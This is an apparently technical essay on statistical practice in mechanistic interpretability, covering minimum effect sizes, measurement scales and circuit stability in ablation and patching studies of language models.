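Llama-3.1-70B's rate had room to move in both directions, but the estimate for mean ablation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17 points. Projection ablation raised the rate in the same model by 10.5 points, which counted as a success (q = 0.00035), yet 10.5 lies well inside the interval for mean ablation, which counted as a failure. The mean-ablation result is therefore compatible with a substantial effect as well as with none, though Pandey may be right that other pathways make up for the loss of the 57 ablated heads, about 1% of the total.

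In a separate test of necessity, the same paper reports a p-value of 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B alongside an effect of −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads. A one-sided test produces a p-value of 1.0 when a large effect goes in the opposite direction from the one tested. The paper describes the result as indistinguishable from random, but mean ablation may have had a sizeable effect in the unexpected direction.

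Adding a minimum effect size would not have helped with the Qwen3-8B cells. A change of zero is below any minimum, so the heads would fail both parts of the rule, and the failure would look more convincing than it should. Measuring the effect in logits helps, because logits can change while the answers stay the same. It also helps to check that some intervention can change the chosen measure. A minimum does make the confidence interval for Llama-3.1-70B informative. If the researchers had chosen 10 points as the smallest change worth reporting, the interval would show that the experiment could not rule out a change of that size.

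### One average for very different prompts

The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the size of their average. In these terms the statistic for a head with a positive average drop is

z = √n / CV,

so with enough prompts even a very uneven effect becomes highly significant. Take the head with an average drop of 0.4 logits on 100 prompts, which passed both parts of the two-part rule. With a standard deviation of 0.5, its CV is 1.25 and its z is 8. If the drops follow a normal distribution, only about 58% of prompts show a drop of 0.3 logits or more, and on about 21% of prompts the model does better without the head.

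Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation in real models. They studied edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, and the circuits that researchers assemble from them. For GPT-2 small, they calculated exact effects by replacing what passed along one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and recording the change in output separately for each input. They did this for the task of picking the right name and for another task, predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

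An edge's exact effect often had a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5, meaning its standard deviation was about half its average. Calculating exact effects takes many runs of the model, so most circuit studies instead estimate them from gradients with a method called edge attribution patching. These estimates often had a CV above 1.

Méloux and colleagues describe the effect of a component as "volatile", which seems too strong for the exact results. With a CV of 0.5 and 100 independent inputs, the standard error is 5% of the average effect, and under a normal distribution the effect would change sign on about 2% of inputs, so the average is a reasonable summary. The gradient-based scores vary much more, and part of that variation comes from the approximation rather than from the model.

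The researchers then examined how far this variation carries over to complete circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search for a circuit on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. It averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their edges. The average conceals a wide range:

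| Model and task | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, picking the right name | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, picking the right name | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, predicting a later year | 0.33 |

Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated fresh datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). One possible reason is that sampling with replacement leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts each time and repeats others.

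Technical settings mattered even more in some cases. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task, the researchers tried seven combinations of settings and compared each resulting circuit with the median one. One circuit shared very few edges with the median circuit (the index was 0.086), yet the two circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of inputs. A researcher who had found only one of these circuits could not have told from its performance that a very different one did about as well.

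Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. The evidence is limited because the exact effects come from one small model and two tasks, and the circuit results all depend on gradient-based estimates. The index also counts every edge equally, so a few borderline edges that drop in and out can lower it even if the strongest edges always appear.

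Requiring a minimum average drop does not solve this problem, as the 0.4-logit head shows, and it adds another cut-off. Heads with effects close to the minimum will pass on one sample of prompts and fail on the next, much as borderline edges do. Readers would learn much more about how widely the claim applies if papers also reported the share of prompts on which the drop reaches the minimum, which is 58% for the 0.4-logit head.

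### Significant results from a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of tests, found small regions of the brain that significantly predicted the emotional content.

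In interpretability, correcting p-values isn't always enough. Méloux and colleagues took BERT, an early language model from Google, replaced its trained weights with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's activations and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these averages whether the review was positive. The probe did better than guessing, even on held-out sentences, and several of the main directions of variation in the activations also correlated with sentiment. A likely reason is that a random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can pick up the words that tend to appear in positive reviews. The information in the activations is real, and more data will make the result more significant, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

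Their remedy is to change the null hypothesis. They compare a probe with probes trained on randomised copies of the same network, instead of with guessing. They calculate the p-value as *Refit the Probe* did, but count the randomised copies whose probes do at least as well, instead of the random ablations that do at least as much damage.

They tried this on three tasks, with 20 random copies in each:

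- For sentiment in BERT, probes on every layer beat guessing by a large margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- In a test of whether BERT's activations identify a word's part of speech, only the middle layers remained significant, with much smaller effects than in the comparison with guessing.
- For the locations of places in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings. The final layers still did clearly better than the copies.

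The sentiment result is weaker than it looks. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant only if it beats all 20. After correction for BERT's 12 layers, no result could have been significant. The experiment does show that beating chance by a wide margin is poor evidence for a representation of sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT lacks one, because the later layers also outperformed the random copies by a larger margin.

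The researchers regard the comparison with random networks as a very low bar. They argue that the deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. Fixing the model, the prompts and the replacement value makes the effect of an ablation well defined, they say, but does not determine whether the mechanism is in the ablated component, because another pathway might be able to produce the same behaviour.

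Whether a minimum effect size would catch a dead-salmon result depends on the baseline researchers use. The sentiment probes did so much better than guessing that they would pass almost any minimum set relative to it. A minimum set relative to random networks would be much harder to reach.

These experiments used probes rather than ablations, and a fully random network has no clean margin for an ablation to reduce. The nearest equivalent in an ablation study is damage that almost any disturbance of the same size would cause. Suppose removing a named direction lowers the margin by 0.4 logits, while removing random directions of the same size lowers it by 0.35 on average. The 0.4 drop exceeds a minimum of 0.3, but only 0.05 logits of it is specific to the named direction. The team would catch this only by applying the minimum to the difference between the ablation and its matched controls.

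## In what units should an ablation effect be measured?

The minimums so far have mostly been in logits, usually 0.3 against a clean margin of 3. A team could also require a minimum drop in probability, accuracy or some standardised score. The same ablation can have a large effect on one scale and a negligible effect on another, so the choice of scale can decide whether a head meets the minimum.

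In the table, p is the right answer's probability in the intact model, and p′ is its probability after the ablation. As before, D is the average drop in the logit difference, s is the standard deviation of the drops across prompts, and M is the clean margin.

| Scale | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | D |
| Log-probability | average of ln p − ln p′ |
| Probability | average of p − p′ |
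| Accuracy | share of prompts answered correctly by the intact model − share answered correctly after ablation |
| Fraction of the clean margin lost | D / M |
| KL divergence | average of Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/P′(t)], where P and P′ are the intact and ablated models' probabilities and the sum covers every possible next token t |
| Paired Cohen's d | D / s |
| Paired rank-biserial correlation | (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋) |

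To calculate the rank-biserial correlation, the team ranks the drops d(i) by size, ignoring their signs. R₊ is the sum of the ranks for prompts where the ablation did damage, and R₋ is the sum for prompts where it helped. Cho and colleagues used a different version, which compares two separate groups.

### The same loss from different starting points

Suppose the model gives almost all its probability to the two names. If ablating a head lowers the correct name's probability from 0.98 to 0.95, the odds fall from 49 to 19, and the logit difference falls by ln(49/19), or 0.95. The table compares this case with the same drop in logit difference on two other prompts.

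| Right name's probability | Logit difference lost | Log-probability lost | Probability lost | KL divergence | Fraction of margin lost | Answer still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 to 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.00006 | 10% | yes |
| 0.98 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 24% | yes |
| 0.62 to 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 200% | no |

If the minimum effect size were a change of 0.1 in probability, the first two prompts' results would fall short and the third would pass, although the head did the same thing each time. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure effects in logits.

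Probability, log-probability and accuracy all saturate when the model is very confident, so they barely change even when the logits change a lot. In an extreme case from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 logits but changes the log-probability by only 0.01. Accuracy also cannot fall any further on a prompt the model already gets wrong.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, in two of its combinations of model and task, ablating the selected components shrank the logit margin but left accuracy essentially unchanged. The paper recommends reporting both. Accuracy is still the natural measure for a claim that the behaviour fails without the component, while the logit difference suits the weaker claim that the behaviour loses much of its margin.

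The choice of unit can also affect where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. It used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 for effects measured in probability but 1.22 for effects measured in logit difference.

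The logit difference has weaknesses too. If an ablation lowers both names' logits by 5, the difference does not change, even though the model may no longer predict either name. The difference can also shrink because the wrong name's logit rises, even if the right name's stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

A single raw logit is harder to interpret, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This may have affected a result in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026). Xu ablated groups of heads and compared each with five random groups of the same size, dividing the extra damage by the standard deviation of the five controls. For one group in Pythia 1B, this score was 1.95 on loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) and −52.5 on the right token's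 logit. Xu suggests that later parts of the model compensate for the missing heads. The ablation may instead have lowered many logits together, which would barely affect the loss. Measuring how much the right token's logit changed relative to the alternatives would help to separate the two explanations.

### A fraction needs a denominator

A drop of 0.3 logits matters more in a model with a margin of 1 than in a model with a margin of 10. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that models often have different absolute logit scales, which is a good reason to report a fraction as well as the drop in logits. The web guide *Criterion E4* defines the fraction as the absolute value of the change divided by the absolute value of the intact model's logit difference. A necessity claim also needs the sign of the change, because without it a head that supports the right answer and one that works against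 it can get the same score.

An ablation effect can also be divided by the clean-against-corrupted spread instead of the clean margin. *Beyond Patching* (2026) defines this spread as the logit difference on a clean prompt minus the logit difference on its corrupted partner. *A Implies B* (2024) uses both kinds of prompt to rescale its patching scores to run roughly from 0 to 1. If the logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, a drop of 0.3 is 10% of the clean margin but 5% of the spread.

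There are also two ways to average a fraction. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on each of two prompts, one with a clean margin of 5 and the other with a clean margin of 0.2. Dividing the average drop by the average margin gives 19%. Averaging the two prompts' own fractions, 10% and 250%, gives 130%. The second method gives very large weight to prompts with clean margins near zero, so the first is the safer default. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which uses an average fractional decrease as its main measure, studied a task with an average logit difference of about 3.5. Even with an average that high, a few such prompts could dominate an average of fractions.

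### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the ablation, so it needs no list of right and wrong answers. But it includes changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and because it is never negative, ablating a head that helps the model can give the same value as ablating one that hinders it.

For small changes it is roughly proportional to the square of the change, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, explain. In the two-name case, the approximation is

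KL ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × d²,

where d is the drop in the logit difference. With a clean margin of 3, a drop of 0.02 logits gives a KL divergence of about 0.000009, and a drop of 0.2 gives about 0.001. The second drop is ten times as large, but its KL divergence is about a hundred times as large. Halving a minimum in KL units therefore does not halve the logit effect that it requires.

KL divergence is also a poor choice for a test against zero. Its true value can't be negative, so its average is above zero for any component that changes the output at all. The test would have to compare the component with matched controls instead.

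Numerical errors can make small values wrong. Yang and colleagues scored each connection in GPT-2 models by the KL divergence that ablating it caused. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, between 19% and 59% of the scores in three experiments were negative or more than 10% off. Most of the errors were in scores below about 10⁻⁶, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still correct. In the two-name example, 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a drop of about 0.007 logits, so the errors should not affect any reasonable minimum. They matter more in 16-bit arithmetic, where only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were correct. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits fixed nearly all of these errors. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), some of Pythia-160M's token probabilities were rounded to zero, which made the KL divergence infinite, so the paper reports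 logit and probability differences instead.

### Standardised effects measure consistency

Paired Cohen's d equals z divided by √n, so it does not grow automatically with the number of prompts, but like z it has no units. The table compares three invented heads. The drops for A and B are normally distributed, while ablating head C lowers the margin by 4 logits on 30 of 100 prompts and raises it by 0.01 on the other 70.

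| Head | Average drop (logits) | Standard deviation | Fraction of a 3-logit margin | Cohen's d | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.995 |
| B | 1.5 | 5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| C | 1.19 | 1.8 | 40% | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The three scales rank the heads in three different orders. Head A has the highest d and almost the highest possible rank-biserial correlation, yet the model performs almost as well without it. Ablating head B causes the largest average drop, although its d is the lowest.

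The low d for head B is still useful because it shows that the average effect describes individual prompts badly. The model does better without the head on about 38% of prompts. Cohen's d also helps a team work out how many prompts it needs. But d and the rank-biserial correlation both measure an effect's consistency rather than its size, so neither is suitable as the only minimum for a necessity claim.

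Researchers who report d often add a verbal label. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rough convention for behavioural research. By this convention, head A's effect is very large and head B's is small.

One reason that the labels don't carry over is that they were meant mainly for comparisons between groups of people, where the standard deviation describes how much people differ. In an ablation study, pairing the two runs removes most of the differences between prompts. If the margin has a standard deviation of s₀ across prompts in both runs, and the two runs' margins have a correlation of r, then

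s = s₀ × √(2(1 − r)).

If scores have a standard deviation (s₀) of 1.5 logits both with and without the ablation, and the two sets of scores correlate at r = 0.99, the standard deviation of their paired differences (s) is only 0.21 logits. A mean drop of 0.2 logits then gives a paired d of 0.94, which conventionally counts as large. Dividing the same drop by s₀ gives 0.13, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

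The choice of prompts also changes d. Similar prompts usually produce similar drops, so a narrower set can raise d even if the average drop stays the same. Averaging within templates, which corrects the significance test for near-copies, also raises d without changing the average drop in logits. With 20 variants per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, d rises by a factor of 1.7, enough to turn a medium effect of 0.5 into a large one of 0.86.

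Scores that use the spread of the controls have a similar problem. Xu points out that in another test, on OLMo 1B, a score of 36 on loss was inflated because the five control groups happened to do very similar amounts of damage. A standard deviation estimated from five controls is very uncertain. If their effects follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

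### Which token, and how large a disturbance?

A sparse autoencoder feature can be active at many tokens, so researchers also have to choose where to ablate it. They often choose the token where it is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the autoencoder then determines where its own features are tested.

Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting values, changing one training choice each time, so that each feature had a counterpart in the others. He removed a feature's contribution at one token and measured the KL divergence of the next-token prediction there. The selected token was the same in two autoencoders for only 13.9% of features, compared with 3.5% by chance. Matches were even rarer when there was more text to select from.

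Much of the apparent disagreement about which features mattered came from the choice of tokens. When each autoencoder used its own tokens, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects came from features having different effects in different autoencoders. When all six used the same tokens, that share fell to about zero. In Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the shared tokens. Both models belong to one family, and Noël's autoencoders were small. However, he also found that the tokens chosen for matching features often differed between released Gemma Scope autoencoders. Averaging over every active position, as Cho and colleagues did, avoids relying on a single token, but which positions are active still depends on the autoencoder.

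Removing a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more than removing a weakly active one, and Noël's second result concerns the size of this change. He compared 40 of a trained autoencoder's most rarely active features with 35 features of similar frequency from an untrained one, using the median of all pairwise ratios between the two groups' effects.

| Measure | Trained relative to untrained | 95% interval | p |
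|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
| KL divergence divided by the size of the disturbance | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

Ablating the trained features does less damage than ablating the untrained ones on the first measure and more on the second, and both differences are significant before any correction. Both measures use the same features and model runs, so the division alone causes the reversal.

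Noël recommends dividing the effect by the size of the disturbance. That is reasonable for comparing how sensitive the model is to different directions, but a necessity claim is about the effect of removing the component's actual contribution. A weakly active feature could have a large effect per unit and still make no material difference when removed. Dividing by size also doesn't fully remove its influence, because KL divergence grows with the square of the size for small disturbances.

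For a necessity claim, it is better to keep the effect in its original units and choose controls that disturb the model by the same amount. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) matched the size of their control edits example by example. Their earlier controls had matched only the number of edited parts, and the change reduced one measured effect by about a third.

### Shares of a total can hide a tiny total

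Ben-Ami and colleagues studied whether video-language models represent that a video has already shown the evidence needed to answer a question. When they added the corresponding direction to a model's activations, the model more often answered instead of saying it lacked evidence. They then examined which of the 32 attention heads in one layer influenced this effect. Two heads they had named in advance ranked first and second. There are 496 possible pairs, so the p-value was 1/496, or 0.002.

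They also calculated the named heads' share of the total effect, a statistic that can be compared between models whose heads have different numbers. In its simplest form, for two named heads out of 32, it is

share = (|D₁| + |D₂|) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + … + |D₃₂|).

Ben-Ami and colleagues warn that a share of the total effect doesn't show how large the effects are, so it should be reported with a minimum magnitude, as theirs is. If the two heads have effects of 0.004 logits each and the effects of all 32 add up to 0.01, the share is 80%, and it is still 80% if every effect is 100 times as large. With a clean margin of 3 logits, the two heads' combined effect would be about 0.3% of the margin in the first case and 27% in the second, assuming that the effects add up. The ranking test doesn't show magnitude either, since two heads can rank first and second in a layer where no head has much effect.

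### What to write in the plan

For the head-ablation example, the plan could specify:

- The metric: the drop in the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, with the drop in accuracy as a secondary measure. If an answer has several tokens, the plan should name the one that counts; *Beyond Patching* uses the first.
- The normaliser: the intact model's average logit difference on the same prompts, with the drop in logits reported beside the fraction.
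- The positions: where to ablate the head and where to read the output, here every token and the last token respectively.
- The aggregation over prompts: average the drops within each template, then across templates, and divide by a clean margin averaged in the same way.
- A check that the metric has room to move by more than the minimum.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating many metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. But if a pass on any of the eight scales could support the claim, the team has 1,152 chances of a pass (144 × 8) instead of 144, so the claim should depend on one scale. The team can compare scales without looking at any ablation results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics on clean and corrupted prompts before choosing an average logit difference, partly because the probability-based scores fell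 within a narrow range.

The same comparison can show whether the metric has room to fall. If the metric hardly differs between clean prompts and corrupted ones on which the behaviour should disappear, an ablation probably can't lower it much either. In one of Xu's tests on OLMo 1B, the intact model chose the right token on only 1% of 2,000 prompts, so no ablation could have met a minimum effect size of even two percentage points of accuracy. The right token's logit had plenty of room to fall, and ablating five heads lowered it by 1.57, a large change, but the model could hardly do the task even before the ablation.

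## How is the minimum effect size chosen?

Once a team has settled on a unit, it needs to set the minimum. Patra and Jha advise researchers to choose the smallest effect that matters, and justify it on practical, clinical or economic grounds, before they see the data. The school district in their example could start from the cost of licences and teachers' time. An attention head has no such cost, so interpretability researchers have based their minimums on a change in the model's answers, a fraction of the clean margin, the effects of comparable components, the level of noise, or a convention.

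The table applies these grounds to the 144-head example, in which the clean margin is 3 logits and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

| Ground | Rule | Minimum drop (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | the average margin falls to zero | 3 |
| Change in behaviour | accuracy falls by 10 percentage points | 1.26 |
| Change in behaviour | the odds of the right name against the wrong one halve | 0.69 |
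| Fraction of the clean margin | half | 1.5 |
| Fraction of a circuit's effect | half the loss from ablating a circuit worth 2 logits | 1 |
| Comparable components | 95th percentile of ordinary heads' effects | 0.09 |
| Noise | three standard errors, 100 prompts | 0.15 |
| Noise | three standard errors, 10,000 prompts | 0.015 |
| Noise | three times a rounding error of 0.125 logits | 0.375 |
| Convention | a tenth of the clean margin | 0.3 |

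The strictest rule requires a drop 200 times as large as the most lenient rule does. A head with a drop of 0.4 logits would pass half of the rules.

### A change in the model's answers

The most direct way to choose a minimum effect size is to base it on a change that a user of the model would notice. The team describes that change in words, then works out how many logits it takes. On a single prompt, the answer flips once the drop exceeds the clean margin. An average drop of 3 logits brings the average margin to zero, and if the margins are spread evenly around their average, the model then prefers the wrong name about half the time.

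A less drastic change needs a smaller drop. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, with or without the head. The intact model is then right on 97.7% of prompts, and accuracy falls by 10 points when the average margin drops by 1.26 logits, from 3 to 1.74. Halving the odds takes a drop of ln 2, or 0.69 logits, whatever the starting margin.

Requiring an effect large enough to flip the model's answer fits the ordinary meaning of "necessary" best, but whether the answer flips depends on the model's confidence as well as on the component. In a model with backup components, few single heads will have an effect that large, so a team that requires a flip may have to conclude, perhaps correctly, that no single head is necessary.

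### A fraction of the margin, or of a circuit's effect

A fraction of the clean margin is easy to calculate but isn't tied to any particular change in behaviour. When the margin falls by a tenth, the right name goes from about 20 times as probable as the wrong one to about 15 times. If the model gives almost all its probability to the two names, the right name's probability falls from 95.3% to 93.7%. A team could reasonably say that a head with this effect contributes to the choice of name, but claiming that the model needs the head would be harder to defend.

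Setting the minimum as a fraction of the clean margin also limits how many components can pass. If the heads' effects add up to the clean margin and none is negative, at most ten heads can each account for at least a tenth of it, and at most two for at least half. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. If 26 heads contributed equally, each would account for less than 4% of the margin, and none would meet a 10% minimum.

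Alternatively, the minimum can be set as a fraction of the effect of ablating the whole circuit. With a minimum of half, a part must account for at least 1 logit if ablating the circuit causes a drop of 2 logits, but only 0.1 if the drop is 0.2. Parts of a weak circuit can therefore pass with smaller effects. The full circuit always passes, because it accounts for all of its own effect.

### A minimum that none of 4,096 subsets reached

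In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) first set the minimum effect size as a fraction of the clean margin, but had to switch to a fraction of the group's effect. The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random ones. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group must be removed to change the answer, and used groups of 12 neurons, which have few enough subsets (2¹², or 4,096) to test every one.

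In the first experiment, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz picked 12 neurons with large measured or estimated effects and removed subsets of them by setting their activations to zero at the last token of the prompt. In the pilot, a subset counted as effective only if removing it lowered the clean margin by at least half. None of the 4,096 subsets met this threshold. Removing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by only 27%, although removing 12 random neurons made almost no difference.

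Before collecting more data, Yavuz replaced this minimum with 30%, 50% and 70% of the full group's effect, and reported the original failure unchanged. The new thresholds were much lower: half of the group's effect is about 13.5% of the clean margin. Many subsets now qualified. Yavuz counted the minimal ones, which reach the threshold but contain no smaller subset that does, and found between 15 and 306 per question. For eight of the ten questions, at least two minimal subsets shared no neurons.

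Changing the minimum also changed the claim. With the original minimum, the experiment tested whether the model depends on these neurons for most of its margin, and it doesn't. The replacement shows how the group's effect is distributed among its members. This is worth knowing, but it could be calculated just as easily for a group with a negligible effect.

Even the 27% depended on the ablation method. When Yavuz used resample ablation, replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. If the minimum effect were 10% of the margin, the group would pass under zero ablation and fail under resample ablation. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about the particular capital.

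In the second experiment, the minimum effect was a flip in the model's answer. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question, and counted a subset of these neurons as effective if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across the three models, 32 questions were suitable. The full group flipped the answer on 28 of them, and 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model.

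In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Both subsets meet the flip standard for necessity under this intervention, so meeting it does not show that a set of neurons is the only one that matters. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a clean margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory. A flip threshold would be expected to produce this pattern, since more subsets can erase a small margin than a large one.

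Copying the activations typically lowered the logit of the right answer, "Scar", by 3.7 and raised that of the wrong answer, "Simba", by 4.1. Roughly half of the movement towards a flip therefore came from promoting the wrong answer.

The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model in the second experiment and one random group per question. Its results on uniqueness apply only within the 12 neurons Yavuz selected, because an equally effective set could exist among the thousands of other neurons. The first experiment is still a useful warning against setting a minimum without knowing how large the effects in a model can be.

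### Comparison with other components

A team can also measure the effects of many comparable components and use a high percentile of those effects, such as the 95th, as the minimum. Suppose the effects of the ordinary heads in the 144-head model average 0.02 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the effects are normally distributed, their 95th percentile is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.04, or about 0.09 logits. *Refit the Probe* used 500 random directions from the same layer to calculate p-values, but the 95th percentile of their effects could also serve as a minimum.

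By definition, about seven of 143 ordinary heads would exceed that percentile, so a team that tests many heads will probably find some that do. The percentile also includes sampling error. If none of the heads had any effect, their estimated drops on 100 prompts would still have a standard deviation of 0.05 logits, which puts the 95th percentile at about 0.08 logits. With 10,000 prompts, the percentile would be about 0.008.

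An early use of this approach in circuit research is Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They wanted to know whether published circuits contained unnecessary edges, and compared each edge with random edges instead of applying a fixed number. The test has four steps:

1. Remove an edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in the circuit's score on the task.
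2. Add a random path to the original circuit, remove one of the newly added edges and record the change. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit.
3. Take as the null hypothesis that the circuit's own edge has a larger effect than a random added edge more than 90% of the time.
4. If the data reject that hypothesis after Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested, classify the edge as unnecessary.

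This test reverses the burden of proof in the two-part rule. An edge stays in the circuit unless the data show that it is unnecessary, so passing the test is weaker evidence than a significant necessity result.

Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in the circuits for picking the right name and for predicting a later year. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and about 50% from the second with little change in how well the circuit matched the model. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation in a small model, passed the test, but they could also remove some of its edges without any noticeable effect. They explain that the random edges used for comparison had almost no effect, so even an edge with a tiny effect looked important.

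The choice of comparison group can also change whether an effect is significant. Knocking out the whole Docstring circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The difference was not significant when random circuits of the same size were drawn from the entire model, where they could include some of the Docstring circuit's edges.

Comparable components are essential as controls, but a minimum effect size based only on them can be far too low if they contribute nothing to the task. It can also be too high, because if half of the comparison heads help with the task, the 95th percentile of their effects may exceed the effect of an important head.

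### A multiple of the noise

If repeating a measurement can change the result by 0.1 logits, an effect of 0.1 logits means little. A team can estimate this noise by repeating the measurement with changes that should make no difference, then require the effect to be several times as large as the noise.

Yavuz's second experiment used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily. Logits between 16 and 32, for example, can change only in steps of 0.125. Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with different batch sizes, and the largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz then counted two neurons as interacting only if their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by at least three times this noise or 5% of the group's effect, whichever was larger. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs met this minimum. Yavuz acknowledges that smaller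 interactions may have gone undetected.

Three times the noise is between 0.375 and 1.5 logits. In the 144-head example, 1.5 logits is half of the clean margin. A team in that position should improve the measurement rather than adopt such a high minimum. It can use 32-bit numbers, as Yavuz did when repeating the first experiment, or average over many prompts so that rounding errors partly cancel.

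*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) judged effects mainly against noise. Lu tested whether mathematical methods from solid-state physics could make language models smaller, and recorded predictions in advance. A pilot study passed only if its main effect exceeded the noise in the baseline by at least three standard deviations (3σ) across at least three random seeds, meaning repeat runs that differ only in their random choices. One idea was to rotate a model's attention weights so that most of the numbers would be close to zero. It failed because the resulting sparsity score, 0.054 ± 0.004, was no better than that of a standard method, principal component analysis.

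Lu calls this an effect-size gate, but it measures how large an effect is relative to the noise, not how important it is. If the standard method had scored 0.03 with the same variation between seeds, the new method would have been about six standard deviations ahead, even though its score was still far below the predicted range of 0.55 to 0.75. With only three seeds, "3σ" is also a weaker requirement than it would be in a large sample. Lu equates it with a t-statistic of at least 4.5 at three degrees of freedom, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. Three standard errors in a large sample give about 0.001.

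Lu set separate limits on magnitude. The rotation idea would fail if its score was below 0.30, however clearly it beat the baseline. Another idea, ignoring tokens beyond a certain distance, would fail if it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 5% or more. It failed because it raised perplexity by 96%. These limits serve as minimum effect sizes, while the 3σ gate is roughly a significance test.

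The minimum effect size needs to be chosen separately from the noise. In the 144-head example, even the head with a drop of 0.02 logits would pass a rule of three standard errors with 10,000 prompts. Noise is useful for checking whether an experiment can measure the minimum that the team has chosen for other reasons.

### The 10% convention

The last option is to use a number that other researchers use. The most explicit proposal comes from Mechanistic Validity, a web-based framework with no named author for judging claims about circuits. Earlier sections mentioned its criteria pages on necessity and effect magnitude. The framework brings existing methods together under common standards and introduces no new measurements.

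Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* page defines necessity as the fraction of the intact model's performance that ablation removes. To pass, a component must score above 0.10, and random components of equal number must score below 0.05. The page interprets the scores as follows:

| Necessity score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | strong |
| 0.30 to 0.80 | moderate |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | weak |
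| Below 0.10 | not necessary |

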